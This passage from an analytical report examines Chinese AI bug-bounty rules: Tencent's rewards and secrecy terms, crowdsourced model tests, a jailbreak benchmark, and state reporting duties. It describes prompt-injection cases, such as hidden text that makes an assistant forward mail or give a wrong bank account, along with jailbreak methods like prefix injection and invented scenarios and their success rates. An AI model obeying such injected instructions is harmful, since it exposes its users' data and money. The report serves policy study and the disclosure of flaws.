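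Companies can still separate system flaws from content flaws by asking who was harmed instead of whether a prompt was involved. Google did this in 2023, when it accepted injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or property, and treated jailbreaks in the user's own session separately. OpenAI (2026) has since opened a bounty for safety problems that may not count as security flaws, including text from an attacker that takes over a victim's agent. By this test, the email attack counts as a system flaw, but talking a chatbot into writing banned text doesn't, because it harms nobody's account.

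Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an assistant give its user the wrong bank account number for a payment. The user is harmed only by the answer, since no data has leaked and the assistant hasn't misused a tool. Whether Tencent's exclusion applies depends on whether the injection itself is an "information security flaw", a term Tencent doesn't define for AI products.

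To decide that, a company would first have to specify which text its assistant may obey, and few bounty rules were written with this in mind. Pan (2026) observed in *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* that the standard rules assume a system whose specified behaviour is deterministic. Tencent could make the email case clear by adding the exception in OpenAI's old rules for flaws with a direct and verifiable security impact, such as stolen mail, but it might still refuse a report about the wrong account number.

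## Payments and the secrecy terms attached to them

When Tencent accepts a report, its reviewers score the flaw from one to ten and multiply the score by a coefficient that depends on the product and how serious the flaw is. The result is the reward in security coins, the response centre's currency. Each coin is worth five yuan, and recipients can exchange coins for cash or gifts. Coins don't normally expire.

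### Tencent's reward table

Tencent publishes the coefficients and the resulting rewards in yuan. The table gives the coefficient in brackets after each range.

| Grade (score) | Other products | Key products | Core products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–2) | 20–40 (4) | 60–120 (12) | 110–220 (22) |
| Medium (3–5) | 75–125 (5) | 270–450 (18) | 525–875 (35) |
| High (6–8) | 330–440 (11) | 2,700–3,600 (90) | 4,020–5,360 (134) |
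| Critical (9–10) | 810–900 (18) | 8,640–9,600 (192) | 12,870–14,300 (286) |

A critical flaw in Yuanbao with a score of nine therefore earns 9 × 286 = 2,574 coins, or 12,870 yuan. The same flaw earns 8,640 yuan in one of Tencent Cloud's AI services, which rank lower, as key products. In a minor product it earns 810 yuan, less than the best-paid medium flaw in Yuanbao.

The coefficient rises with the grade, so in a core product a score of five, the top of the medium grade, earns 875 yuan, while a score of six earns 4,020. This is a problem for chatbot reports because only an attack that works "stably" can be graded above medium. An injection that succeeds one time in ten could therefore be limited to 875 yuan, however much damage it does when it works.

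The rewards can also be smaller than the value of what someone could steal by using the flaw. Tencent normally rates a flaw as high-risk if it lets one user obtain virtual goods worth more than 5,000 yuan, and one of its examples is unlimited free use of its cloud servers. A flaw that gave unlimited free use of a paid Tencent Cloud AI service would probably qualify too. A white hat who reported it would get 2,700 to 3,600 yuan.

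Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other flaws of similar severity, often because the company classed its AI products as core assets, as Tencent does with Yuanbao. But no company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for other flaws.

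### What the assistant's flaws would earn

Tencent's table sets very different rewards for the four outcomes in the earlier example of a web-browsing assistant on Yuanbao's website. Banned text earns nothing, and hidden instructions probably earn nothing either. If the hidden instructions contained a working internal password and Tencent didn't apply its AI exclusion, they would earn 110 to 220 yuan.

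Cross-site scripting (XSS) that runs when someone opens a shared Yuanbao conversation would normally be a medium flaw, for which Tencent pays 525 to 875 yuan. If Tencent treated Yuanbao like QQ Mail and rated the flaw high, it would pay 4,020 to 5,360 yuan.

Tencent scores all server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws at the key-product rate, so one that returns the whole page earns 7 × 90 × 5 = 3,150 yuan. This is 1,540 yuan less than the 4,690 it would earn in Yuanbao at the core rate, but more than the 385 it would earn in a minor product at the ordinary rate.

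The SSRF reward also depends on what the request returns. Partial text earns 2,700 yuan, images alone earn 360, and no returned content earns 270. If a chatbot returns only a summary, the white hat earns ten times more if reviewers count it as partial text than if they count it as nothing.

Tencent would pay the most for a report of a conversation that let an attacker run commands on its servers, because it rates that as critical. It rates a leak of users' identities as critical only on platforms such as WeChat, QQ and the game Honor of Kings, or later platforms of the same size, and it doesn't say whether Yuanbao is big enough. If Yuanbao isn't, a large leak from it could count as high-risk, which earns at most 5,360 yuan.

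If a white hat submitted a new injection technique as security intelligence instead, Tencent would pay at most 875 yuan, because it grades new attack techniques as medium and pays for them from the same table.

Tencent has stopped accepting general reports about flaws in third-party software, which would include vLLM, and refers finders to the developer and to China's national vulnerability platforms. It still wants reports of third-party flaws that affect a Tencent service, but it gives no reward if the flaw became public less than three months ago and Tencent is already rolling out the repair.

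### Bonuses

For a critical flaw, the bonus can be larger than the basic reward. Tencent adds at least 30,000 yuan after tax for a high-quality report of a critical flaw in a core product, and 10,000 to 30,000 yuan for one in a key product. Including the basic reward, a report of a critical flaw in Yuanbao could earn 42,870 yuan or more. Tencent doesn't define "high-quality" for this bonus, so a white hat can't be sure of getting it.

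Tencent also awards up to 5,000 yuan for the quality of a report. Its example is an attack that needs several accounts or steps. It wants the white hat to explain each step and include material such as the web requests, a script that reproduces the attack in one click, or a list of the inputs tried, with logs. The logs would be especially useful for a chatbot, because reviewers could see from them how often an injection worked. The award could also exceed the payment for the flaw itself, since a medium flaw earns at most 875 yuan even in a core product.

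Each month Tencent also gives at least 5,000 yuan after tax to people who have made an outstanding contribution to its security and whose reports show an original approach or concern a problem with wide effects. Any number of people can win, and some months may have no winner. None of these bonuses is specific to AI products.

Tencent's rewards used to depend less on which product had the flaw. Its *TSRC Temporary Reward Regulations*, issued in 2018 for foreign reporters, set a basic reward of 1,080 to 1,200 coins (5,400 to 6,000 yuan) for a critical flaw in any product. The current Chinese standard lists the same coefficients Tencent used before May 2020. Tencent now pays more than twice as much for a critical flaw in a core product, and less than a sixth as much for one in a minor product. Yuanbao therefore joined the bounty programme at a good time, at least for people who find system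 flaws in it. The 2018 rules also offered an extra 10,000 to 30,000 yuan for high-risk flaws in the main phone apps, whereas the fixed cash bonus now covers only critical flaws.

### Rewards in dollars

Under its English policy, Tencent states rewards in US dollars and lists the amounts on the bounty platform YesWeHack, on a page updated on 3 August 2026 (Tencent, 2026). White hats report flaws to Tencent's own centre. Tencent then sends eligible reports to YesWeHack, where the white hats claim the money. Tencent's *Receiving bounties for valid reports* (2023) describes the same route, so it has existed since at least April 2023.

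White hats must be adults and pass an identity check to be paid through YesWeHack. But the English policy lets children aged 13 and over take part with a parent's consent, so it isn't clear how they would be paid.

Alibaba and Ant Group also publish dollar amounts:

| Programme | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, core products | $30 | $100 | $600 | $5,000 |
| Tencent, other products | $20 | $50 | $400 | $1,200 |
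| Alibaba, core business | $30–50 | $100–150 | $1,000–1,300 | $2,500–3,250 |
| Alibaba, normal business | $20–30 | $50–80 | $400–520 | $1,000–1,300 |
| Ant Group | $80 | $250 | $1,100 | $2,500 |

At seven yuan to the dollar, Tencent's dollar rewards for core products are close to its yuan rewards, except for critical flaws. There, the $5,000 reward converts to 35,000 yuan, well above the basic yuan reward but below the total with the bonus.

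The dollar rewards for other products are close to the Chinese rewards for key products, and the dollar table has no equivalent of the lowest Chinese tier. For example, the Chinese standard puts the assets of Tencent's separately listed music company in the lowest tier, where a critical flaw earns at most 900 yuan. But the English policy includes QQ Music, which that company runs, among the products with a reward of $1,200, or about 8,400 yuan.

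Alibaba and Ant Group pay more than Tencent for high-risk flaws and less for critical ones. Their rates are a poor guide to what companies pay for AI flaws, though, because neither names an AI product in its terms. Ant lists payment and banking sites and any other applications named on its response centre's website.

### Advertised maximums and money paid

Companies often advertise much larger sums than those in their tables. Ant offers a bonus of $1,337 to $31,337 for some critical flaws, such as one that gives control of an important server. According to a notice reproduced by FireBounty, a directory of bounty policies, Tencent offered up to $140,000 for one flaw in its operating system for servers and connected devices during a campaign from June to December 2020. Paganini (2020), in *TikTok launched a public bug bounty program*, reported a maximum of $14,800 for a critical flaw in TikTok,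 which ByteDance owns. It is unclear whether anyone earned any of these maximums.

There is less evidence of what companies have paid. Tencent's *TSRC Bounty Announcement of January, 2020* thanks 55 people who reported verified flaws that month and names three who each received a bonus of 2,000 coins, or 10,000 yuan, on top of ordinary rewards that the notice doesn't total. According to SecurityWeek's *Alibaba’s Lazada Launches Public Bug Bounty Program*, Lazada, Alibaba's shopping platform in Southeast Asia, paid more than $150,000 through an invitation-only bounty that began in January 2020. The payments by Ctrip and Butian described earlier are older.

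None of these payments is known to have been for a flaw in an AI product. On YesWeHack, Tencent's programme shows 15 reports but leaves the average and largest rewards blank. Ant's page shows no figures for reports or rewards.

Tencent publishes one indirect record of its spending, a leaderboard that shows each white hat's online name and contribution value. This value is calculated in the same way as the basic reward in coins, so multiplying it by five gives a rough estimate of that person's basic rewards in yuan. The highest title, "authoritative expert", requires a value of 200,000, equivalent to about one million yuan. But the totals aren't broken down by product, so they don't show what Tencent has paid for flaws in Yuanbao.

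### What white hats may publish

Tencent bans white hats from publishing or passing on a flaw in any form without its permission. The ban covers the technical details, the report, and how Tencent handled and discussed it. A white hat who breaks the rule can lose the reward and the account.

Researchers can get permission to publish only after Tencent has fixed the flaw. Even then, Tencent recommends a general technical article that doesn't name the product. This has some merit for AI flaws, since the same prompt injection may work on several companies' assistants, and other developers need to understand the method more than they need the product's name. But Yuanbao's users couldn't tell that the article was about a product they use.

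Tencent's English policy is stricter about the form of the permission. A white hat may publish only after Tencent has closed the report, the flaw has been repaired, and the white hat has received authorisation in writing. Tencent must also approve the content.

These conditions don't work well for rejected reports. If Tencent decides that a report describes an ordinary bug, it closes the ticket and may never repair anything, so the white hat might never get permission to publish. One could argue that the ban no longer applies, because Tencent itself has said that there is no security flaw. Neither the Chinese standard nor the English policy settles this, so a white hat whose jailbreak Tencent has rejected can't be sure of being allowed to publish it. There is no reward left to lose, but Tencent could still close the account, which matters to anyone who hopes to earn money from later reports.

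Alibaba asks participants in its HackerOne programme not to discuss the programme or any flaws, even repaired ones, outside it without the company's express consent. Ant Group tells white hats to keep flaws strictly confidential and refuses credit and payment if they publish before the repair. Its YesWeHack page has no separate rule for publication afterwards. Chinese law also limits what white hats may publish, whatever a company allows.

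### Who may use the report

Under the English policy, a white hat also gives Tencent a permanent, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use the report. Tencent may copy, change, test and publish the report, build commercial products from it and let others do the same. The licence is non-exclusive, so the white hat keeps the right to use the work, but the secrecy rule still bars them from publishing it without Tencent's approval.

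Tencent doesn't limit the licence to reports that it rewards. If someone submits a hundred prompts that jailbreak Yuanbao, Tencent can refuse to pay and still use the prompts to test or train its models. A rejected report of an ordinary web flaw usually has little further value, but a collection of working jailbreaks can be valuable test data even if no single prompt counts as a security flaw. This is why 0DIN can sell findings based on jailbreak reports.

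The Chinese standard contains no such licence. Under it, the response centre asks for the reporter's permission before publishing an analysis of a case, whereas the English licence would let the centre publish without asking. The English policy is also part of the response centre's Terms of Service, which may add further conditions.

### Protection from legal action

Alibaba makes the clearest promise to white hats. It treats testing that follows its HackerOne policy as authorised and says it will not take legal action over it. If someone else sues the white hat, Alibaba will make it known that the testing complied with the policy.

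This promise would have been useful to Yuan Wei, the WooYun member in the Jiayuan case, but it doesn't bind prosecutors, and Alibaba doesn't say whether "legal action" includes a complaint to the police. It also covers only conduct that follows the policy, so someone who tests a Qwen chatbot needs to check the list of targets first.

HackerOne's record of Alibaba's policy has a separate field for an "AI safe harbor", a promise of legal protection for testers, but the field is blank. This isn't strong evidence that Alibaba refused such protection, because the policy was last updated in July 2023 and HackerOne may have added the field later.

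Tencent promises thanks and rewards to people who act in the spirit of white hats, but neither its Chinese standard nor its English policy contains a promise not to sue them. One could still appear in the Terms of Service or in the two codes of conduct that testers must follow. In the Chinese standard, Tencent reserves the right to take legal action against people who use testing as an excuse to steal data, harm users or disrupt a service. The same clause covers publishing a flaw before it is repaired, so a white hat who publishes too early could face legal action as well as the loss of an account.

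Ant's YesWeHack page has no promise of legal protection either. Piao and colleagues found some form of this protection, known as safe harbour, in 67 per cent of company disclosure policies that mention AI and 18 per cent of those that don't. Tencent's English policy names two AI products but has no safe harbour clause.

### Does secrecy protect users or the company?

In its FAQ, Tencent denies that the rewards are hush money meant to hide security problems. It describes them as a sign of thanks and respect, and says that keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed protects users and is common practice in the industry.

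Secrecy makes sense before the repair. If a white hat published the XSS flaw in Yuanbao while the website was still vulnerable, criminals could copy the attack the same day. That risk is a weaker reason to require permission to publish after the repair. Some delay would still make sense for phone apps, because many users take weeks to install an update. It could also make sense for a model, where a repair may block one wording of an attack and leave others working. But these are reasons for a longer wait, and Tencent's rule sets no date after which a white hat may publish without permission.

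Critics object that secrecy makes a company's decisions hard to check. Piao and colleagues note that researchers have accused AI companies of "security through obscurity", or depending on attackers not knowing how a system works. They cite studies in which bug hunters complained of slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback. They also describe a team that warned several providers of commercial language software about an attack using invisible changes to text. The team got little response, and most of the providers didn't fix the flaw at the time. The case is public because the team published its account. Under Tencent's terms, it would have needed the company's approval to do so.

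To address fears of silent rejection, Tencent promises, as described earlier, that staff will explain every decision to ignore a report and won't make quiet repairs. But a white hat who thinks the explanation is wrong can't publish the exchange without breaking the secrecy rule. Publishing could also bring the penalty for made-up stories about the centre, since the centre would presumably decide what counts as made up.

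The centre's monthly notices could provide some outside check, but the January 2020 notice gives only the number of successful reporters and the names of three bonus winners, not the number of reports Tencent rejected or the products they concerned. In August 2026 the front page of the centre's English website still displayed notices covering late 2021 and early 2022. Monthly counts of accepted and ignored reports for each product would show how often Tencent turns down reports about Yuanbao, without revealing any flaw that attackers could use.

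## Crowdsourced tests of Chinese AI products

Tencent's bounty excludes reports about the content its models produce, but the organisers of a crowdsourced test can choose to accept such reports. China announced the results of its first national public test of large models in September 2025. The organisers counted harmful output as a flaw, and they tested products from companies including Tencent.

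### How a test runs

The client, usually the company that makes the product, chooses the targets and dates, and a platform such as Butian or Vulbox runs the test. For a web-browsing assistant, the client has to decide whether white hats may attack only the model or also the website, the phone app and the browsing tool.

The platform decides which white hats to admit and verifies their identities, which avoids the identification problem in the Jiayuan case. Reviewers reject duplicate reports and grade the rest. The client pays for accepted reports, and the results normally stay private.

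Because testing has a time limit, a company can keep the chatbot's model, hidden instructions and filters unchanged until the test ends, so that reviewers check the same product the white hats attacked. The company can also pay for jailbreaks without committing to pay for reworded versions of them for years.

Duplicate reports are harder to handle. One white hat might get a recipe for poison by asking for a scene in a novel, and another might get the same recipe by asking for a chemistry lesson. These could be one flaw or two, so if only the first finder is paid, the rules need to define a duplicate before the test begins.

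We have not found Butian's or Vulbox's rules or prices for AI products, so it is unclear whether either platform pays for jailbreaks.

### The 2025 national test

The national test covered 15 products from ten companies. White hats found 281 flaws, or about 19 per product. The organisers classed 177 of them (63 per cent) as specific to large models and the other 104 as conventional. We have not found an official announcement that confirms these totals, names the organisers, or gives the testing dates, the number of white hats, the rewards or the grading rules.

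One of the five main findings was that products gave harmful output, though Tencent's response centre doesn't reward reports of it. Both policies can be reasonable, because a national test is partly a survey of how products behave, while a response centre pays for reports that its own developers can act on.

The white hats also found information leaks. This category could cover flaws of very different seriousness, from a chatbot that recites its hidden instructions to one that shows a stranger's conversations.

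Prompt injection was the most common flaw, but this result depends on how the organisers sorted the reports. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while harmful output and information leaks are kinds of damage, so an injection that makes an assistant reveal private messages could be counted as either prompt injection or an information leak. If the organisers had sorted every report by damage, prompt injection would not have been a category.

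Testers also found that products put weak limits on resource use. For example, an attacker might get a chatbot to write extremely long answers or call the same tool repeatedly, which costs the company money and can slow the service for other users. A standing bounty is a poor way to find such flaws, since Tencent disqualifies white hats who overload its services. In a crowdsourced test, the client can agree in advance on how much load is safe.

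Finally, the tests found that conventional flaws persist, about seven per product. This supports Gao Lei's complaint that testers neglect the system around the model.

The 63 per cent share is uncertain because it depends on how the organisers counted variants. If every three of the 177 model-specific flaws were different wordings of one weakness, there would be only 59. The model-specific share would then be 36 per cent, and most flaws would be conventional.

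### Did four companies have safer products?

The results also included a claim that products from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu had fewer flaws. We have found no published flaw counts per product, no figures for testing effort and no severity grades, so outsiders can't check the claim or tell how large the difference was.

Even accurate counts could mislead if white hats spent more time on some products than on others. Suppose two chatbots each have 30 flaws, and each white hat has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given one. If ten white hats test the first chatbot independently, the chance that at least one finds a given flaw is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent, so they should find about 12. If forty test the second, they should find about 26, more than twice as many, although the two chatbots are equally secure.

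White hats choose where to spend their time, and they may prefer products that are famous, easy to register for or likely to pay well. The products may also have different numbers of features. A chatbot that can't open web pages, for example, has no browsing tool to attack, so it may have fewer flaws.

Duplicate reports could show how thorough the testing was. Suppose one group of white hats finds 20 flaws in a chatbot, and a second group, working separately, finds 15, including ten that the first group also found. The second group has found half of the first group's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws, the chatbot has about 30. Together the groups have found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The true number of flaws is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones, but even a rough estimate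 would be more useful than just a count of the flaws found. To make such estimates possible, the organisers would have to publish how many duplicates each product received and who found what.

Severity also matters. One flaw that lets an attacker run commands on its servers puts a product in more danger than ten flaws that each produce a rude answer.

The four companies may still have had better security. Tencent has taken outside reports since 2012 and Alibaba also runs a bounty, so white hats may already have found many easy flaws in their login systems and websites. This explanation is weaker for Zhipu, where the Future of Life Institute found no bounty for model flaws in July 2025.

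### A benchmark with a common set of questions

On 2 July 2026 in Beijing, the Chinese data company Dongbi Technology Data and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics presented a test of 38 Chinese and foreign models with more detailed results (China Science Daily, 2026). The test was a benchmark rather than a crowdsourced test, and it measured the models against a fixed set of 313 high-risk questions about science and technology.

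When the testers asked for dangerous information directly, they got it 7.6 per cent of the time. The success rate was much higher when they disguised the request:

| Form of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 7.6% |
| Emotional disguise with examples | 26.5% |
| Emotional disguise | 30.7% |
| Prefix injection | 43.4% |
| Invented scenario | 51.3% |
| Invented scenario with examples | 53.8% |

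In prefix injection, the attacker typically tells the model to begin its answer with words of agreement, which makes a refusal less likely. Adding examples made attacks based on invented scenarios slightly more effective but didn't help those based on emotional appeals, so combining techniques doesn't always make an attack stronger.

These figures are another reason to distrust raw flaw counts. If one product in a crowdsourced test attracted white hats who were good at inventing scenarios and another attracted testers who asked directly, the first would look much worse even if the models were identical.

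The benchmark also suggests a way to grade content flaws. The testers compared answers with a collection of scientific papers and encyclopaedia entries, and found that 80.5 per cent of the answers were fairly reliable and 55.1 per cent combined high reliability with a high risk of misuse. A working recipe for a poison is more dangerous than an invented one, so a response centre or crowdsourced test could pay more for a report when the harmful answer is correct. To judge correctness, reviewers would need specialist knowledge that most security staff don't have.

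However, a benchmark of this kind can't replace the national test, because it would have missed all 104 conventional flaws. Asking a model 313 questions won't reveal that its website runs an attacker's code or that its servers show one user's conversations to another.

### How little companies publish themselves

The companies' own publications seldom fill these gaps. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to Lianhe Zaobao (2026), citing Reuters, the firm found safety results tied to a specific model for only 31 of them (3.6 per cent). For nine of those, the results were available by the day of release.

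SemiAnalysis counted only specific results, such as how well a model resisted jailbreaks, and not general statements that a company had tested its model. For example, DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and attack tests, but Arab48 (2026) pointed out in its account of the study that describing a policy is different from publishing a result for a particular version. Similarly, readers can't connect the national test's total of 281 flaws to any one product.

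The firm warned against treating its percentages as a safety ranking, partly because companies name and count their versions differently. It also said a missing result doesn't prove that no test took place. The same is true of crowdsourced tests, because clients normally keep the results private. A company could have commissioned several tests of its chatbot without outsiders knowing.

### Later tests, agents and repairs

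We have found no second national crowdsourced test in 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the first batch of this year's assessments by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Companies register to take part in these assessments, which appear to be separate from the national crowdsourced test.

We have also found no public crowdsourced test of Chinese agents, although the government has recognised the risks of agents. On 14 September 2026 China published a new version of its AI safety governance framework. According to Arab48, it warns that agents able to use networks, run programs and handle files may take real actions beyond their intended limits if monitoring or isolation is weak.

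Attacks on agents should be easier to judge than attacks on chatbots. For the email attack described earlier, the organisers can give each white hat a mailbox of invented messages and check whether any reach an outside address, so reviewers don't have to argue about whether an answer was harmful. But the organisers would have to keep the agent away from real accounts and outside systems, because a successful attack could do actual damage.

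We also found no evidence on whether the companies repaired the 281 flaws. A reviewer could check most of the conventional ones by repeating the original attack. Prompt injections take more work to check. If one used to succeed one time in ten, a reviewer would again need to make 29 attempts and see them all fail, and would then have to try other wordings.

A second round with new white hats wouldn't show whether the products had improved, since a lower total of flaws could also reflect less effort. The organisers could learn more by retesting the original 281 flaws and publishing how many remained.

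## What must be reported to the state

A company that accepts a report of a flaw may also have to tell the government about it, sometimes before the flaw is fixed. This duty comes mainly from the Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued them on 12 July 2021 with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the national internet regulator. The provisions took effect on 1 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and contain nothing specific to AI models.

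### What the 2021 rules require

The rules give different duties to product providers and network operators. A product provider supplies hardware or software. The Cybersecurity Law defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides a service over one. Tencent is both, because it supplies the Yuanbao app and runs the app's servers. Its duties therefore depend on where a flaw is.

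*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), written for clients of the law firm Han Kun, lists the duties of a provider that learns of a flaw in its product. The provider must verify the flaw at once, assess the possible damage and arrange a repair. Within two days it must report the flaw to the industry ministry's information-sharing platform, known as NVDB. If the flaw comes from another company's component, the provider must notify that company. If users have to install an update, the provider must warn them and help them install it.

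An operator must verify and repair flaws in its own systems, but Duan and Xie list no duty to report them to the ministry. A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has severe consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, while an ordinary operator faces 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

Article 5 of the *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, available in English from HackerOne, requires providers and operators to keep a channel open for reports of flaws and to keep records of those reports for at least six months. A company that ran a public chatbot in China without such a channel would be breaking this rule. The regulations encourage rewards for white hats but do not require them.

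Sources differ on when the two days begin. The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021) counts them from the filing of a report. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counts them from the discovery of the flaw. If a white hat reports a flaw in Tencent's Yuanbao app on a Thursday, the company's promised verdict within three working days could come as late as the following Tuesday. Two days from the report end on Saturday, possibly before anyone at Tencent has confirmed the flaw exists. Two days from the verdict end on the next Thursday. The later date makes more sense for chatbots, because reviewers often can't reproduce a fault at the first attempt, but a cautious company would file early.

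### Publication, foreigners and collection platforms

White hats have no two-day duty of their own. The rules encourage them to tell the provider, and also to tell any of four state platforms. The limits on publishing, however, do apply to them:

- They may not publish a product flaw before the provider has dealt with it. Anyone who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess the flaw with the provider and report to the industry and public security ministries, which handle publication.
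- They must publish advice on repair or prevention together with the flaw, and may not exaggerate the danger.
- They may not publish or supply tools made specifically for exploiting a flaw.
- During major national events, they need the approval of the Ministry of Public Security.

The rule is stricter for hosted services. White hats may not publish details of flaws in systems that an operator is currently using, and the ban has no exception for repaired flaws. One could argue that the ban lapses after a repair because the flaw is no longer in the system. Even then, Tencent's own secrecy terms would require a white hat to get the company's permission before publishing details of a flaw in Yuanbao's website.

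The rules also forbid anyone to share information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's own provider. A white hat in China may therefore tell OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT. But if the same attack, such as a prompt injection, also works on Alibaba's Qwen, telling OpenAI about the Qwen flaw could break the rule.

It is also unclear how the ban applies to foreign bounty platforms. Because HackerOne is American, a white hat in China who uses it to report to Alibaba gives an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation. Alibaba could argue that HackerOne receives the report on its behalf. But the exception covers only the provider, and the rules don't settle whether that includes the provider's agent.

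Organisations that run public platforms for collecting flaws in other companies' products must register them with the industry ministry, under separate measures in force since January 2023. Companies that collect reports only to repair their own products and systems are exempt, so most response centres don't need to register, but Butian and Vulbox do. IT之家's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) lists the first 18 signatories of a pact on platform conduct in order of registration. They include Butian, Vulbox, NVDB and Alibaba Cloud's crowdsourced testing platform. The pact covers user management, events and each stage from collecting a flaw to publishing it.

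### A hosted chatbot, an app and open weights

If a white hat gets Yuanbao's browsing tool to fetch a page from Tencent's internal network, the flaw is on Tencent's servers, and users have nothing to install. According to Duan and Xie, Tencent is acting as a network operator in this case and must repair the flaw, but the two-day reporting duty doesn't apply.

The required contents of a filing support this reading. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a provider must give the product's name, model and version, along with the flaw's technical features, harm and reach. Unlike an app, a hosted chatbot may change several times a week without showing users a version number. The drafting history also supports this reading. The 2019 draft, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), covered providers of both products and services and set a repair deadline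 for each, but the ministries left service providers out of the final version.

By contrast, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, extends the two-day duty to network operators. Duan and Xie's version follows the rules' structure more closely, since Article 7 sets the filing duty for product providers and Article 8 requires operators only to verify and repair.

Tencent still has legal duties when a flaw is in a hosted service. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 22 before the 2026 renumbering) covers providers of services as well as products. They must act at once on a security defect, tell users and report to the authorities as the regulations require. The article sets no deadline, so the best reading is that a company has a general duty to report a flaw in a hosted chatbot but no clear two-day limit. Many companies would probably file within two days anyway,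 because over-reporting carries little legal risk.

A flaw in the Yuanbao app is a simpler case. Tencent supplies the app, so it must report the flaw within two days and tell users if they need to update. Some flaws involve both the app and the server. If the app runs code that the server should have made harmless, Tencent could call this a server flaw and fix it there, but the app is still a product that puts its users at risk, so treating it as a product flaw is safer.

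Open weights are harder to classify. A model's weights are the numbers set in training, and a developer such as DeepSeek lets anyone download them. A downloaded file resembles a product, and some older file formats can run hidden code when a user loads them, which is an ordinary software flaw. It is much less clear that the weights contain a "vulnerability" if the model obeys instructions hidden in an email. The developer also can't repair copies that other people have downloaded and altered, but it can publish new weights and warn users, which is roughly what the duty to support downstream users would require.

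Serving software, such as vLLM, is clearly a product, but its provider may be a loose group of volunteers in several countries. The rules cover activity within China, so they have little, if any, force over foreign maintainers. But if a Chinese company sells a product containing vLLM, a flaw in vLLM is also a flaw in that product, and the company would have to report it to the state and notify vLLM's developers.

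Tencent tells white hats who find such flaws in third-party products to report them to both the developer and the national platforms, but they can comply with the rules by telling only the developer.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known dispute over the rules involved Log4j, a free third-party program that records events in Java applications. The American Apache Software Foundation maintains it. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told Apache about a flaw that let attackers run code on a server by getting it to record a short piece of text. The flaw became public on 9 December, and criminals began using it within hours.

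The industry ministry later said its platform learned of the flaw from other security organisations on 9 December, about two weeks after Apache did. On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't realised at first how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time.

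Cary and Del Rosso infer from this case that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's products. The case only partly supports that conclusion. Alibaba Cloud wasn't the provider of Log4j, and the exception for foreign providers allowed it to tell Apache. The ministry also withdrew a partnership instead of imposing the fine that the rules set for a provider, which suggests that Alibaba Cloud had failed in its duties as a partner rather than broken Article 7.

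But Alibaba Cloud also sold services that used Log4j, so the ministry may have considered it a flaw in Alibaba's own products. Either way, other companies would have learned that the ministry expected to hear about serious flaws early, no matter who wrote the software. A company that found a similar flaw in vLLM today would have good reason to tell the ministry at the same time as the developer.

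### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The 2021 rules don't define "security vulnerability", but a national standard from 2020, GB/T 28458, defines it as a weakness in a network product or service that somebody could exploit to damage its security and affect its normal operation. The standard isn't binding, but it shows how Chinese specialists use the term.

A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward its user's mail fits that definition, because an attacker exploits a weakness and private data leaves the service. A jailbreak that produces a recipe for poison is a poor fit, since the service keeps running and nobody's data is exposed. One could argue that it still counts because it defeats a safety filter, which is part of the product's security. If the ministry accepted this argument, a provider might have to report every new wording of a jailbreak within two days, which would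 be unworkable for a popular app.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition, so CVE numbers should be assigned to the software around the model. NVIDIA sells AI hardware and publishes models, so it benefits from a narrow definition. CVE policy also has no force in Chinese law. Still, the distinction is workable for Chinese companies, which could report an injection when the surrounding software lets it cause damage and handle bad text under the rules on content.

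### Illegal output, incidents and the 2026 amendments

A jailbreak can create a duty to report even if it isn't a vulnerability. Three other laws apply at different points:

| Source of the duty | What triggers it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, Article 14 | Illegal content | No fixed number of days |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 24 | A security defect in a product or service | No fixed number of days |
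| Incident-reporting measures | An incident that has done serious harm | Four hours for most companies |

The generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by further training the model, and report to the authorities. The duty applies to illegal text however the user obtained it, so a jailbreak that makes Yuanbao produce banned political text would trigger the duty, but one that makes it swear may not.

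Tencent's response centre can therefore refuse to pay for a jailbreak, but it may still have to act on the report. Once an employee reads a report containing illegal output, Tencent has arguably discovered that output. Article 15 also requires providers to run a complaints channel for the public, and the response centre could forward the report to the staff who handle complaints.

The second part of Article 14 may put white hats at risk. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must act against that person, for example by restricting or suspending the account, and report to the authorities. A white hat extracting banned text could look like such a user in the company's logs, and Article 14 has no exception for testing. Someone who wants to test for jailbreaks therefore needs the company's permission beforehand, preferably with named test accounts.

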